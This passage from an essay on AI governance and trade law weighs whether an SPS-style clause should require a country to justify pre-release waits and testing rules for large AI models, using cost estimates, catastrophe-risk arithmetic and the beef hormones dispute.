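The best reason to require A to explain its rules is that a protectionist government could have written the same ones. Suppose A's leading developer trains its models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. The rules would apply to all countries alike, but in practice they would burden only larger foreign models. The 90-day wait would also give the domestic developer time to respond to a rival's product before customers could buy it.

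If the large model would earn $2 million a day in A, the delay costs its developer $180 million in lost or postponed sales. If developers replace their models every six months, the delay also uses up half of the model's time as the newest product. C's developer cannot vote in A's elections, so A's government would have little reason to consider these losses unless it had a duty to justify the rule.

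A government might also be tempted to use a national test before release to learn the secrets of rival countries' developers, a risk Trager and colleagues raise about international monitoring. If A demanded a model's full internal data to check whether it gave dangerous answers, an SPS-style clause would let C propose a less intrusive test. An honest government might also find, by considering alternatives, that 30 days would be enough.

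### The burden on the cautious

Critics of an SPS-style clause can reply that it would make A justify its rule without requiring anything of B, even though B's untested models may endanger everyone. A would also have to pay for research into products that other countries' companies had created and understood much better than A did. A poor country might give up its stricter rule as soon as it received a complaint.

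The deeper objection is that the evidence A needs may not exist. Suppose the wait costs developers and customers $180 million but would prevent a catastrophe that might otherwise occur and cost $1 trillion. The wait is then worthwhile if the chance of that catastrophe exceeds $180 million ÷ $1 trillion, or about 1 in 5,600. Ruling out a risk of that size would take a record of nearly 17,000 releases without a catastrophe, and no test of a model's abilities can measure it. Sykes identified the same problem with hormones in beef.

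Exporters could fairly object to this calculation that a government free to choose its own figure for the chance of catastrophe can justify almost any rule. If A put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the wait would seem well worth its cost, but at 1 in 100,000 it would cost far more than it saved. Judges would have to pick a number themselves or accept A's, and the 2008 hormones ruling suggests that they should accept A's if respected experts had reached it by sound reasoning.

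Drafters could remove the special treatment of B by adding a floor to the clause. B would then have to test models above 10²⁶. A would still have to justify every requirement it added beyond that, so it would have much more reason than under a Basel-style clause to fight for a strict standard, or to keep the others from adopting a weak one.
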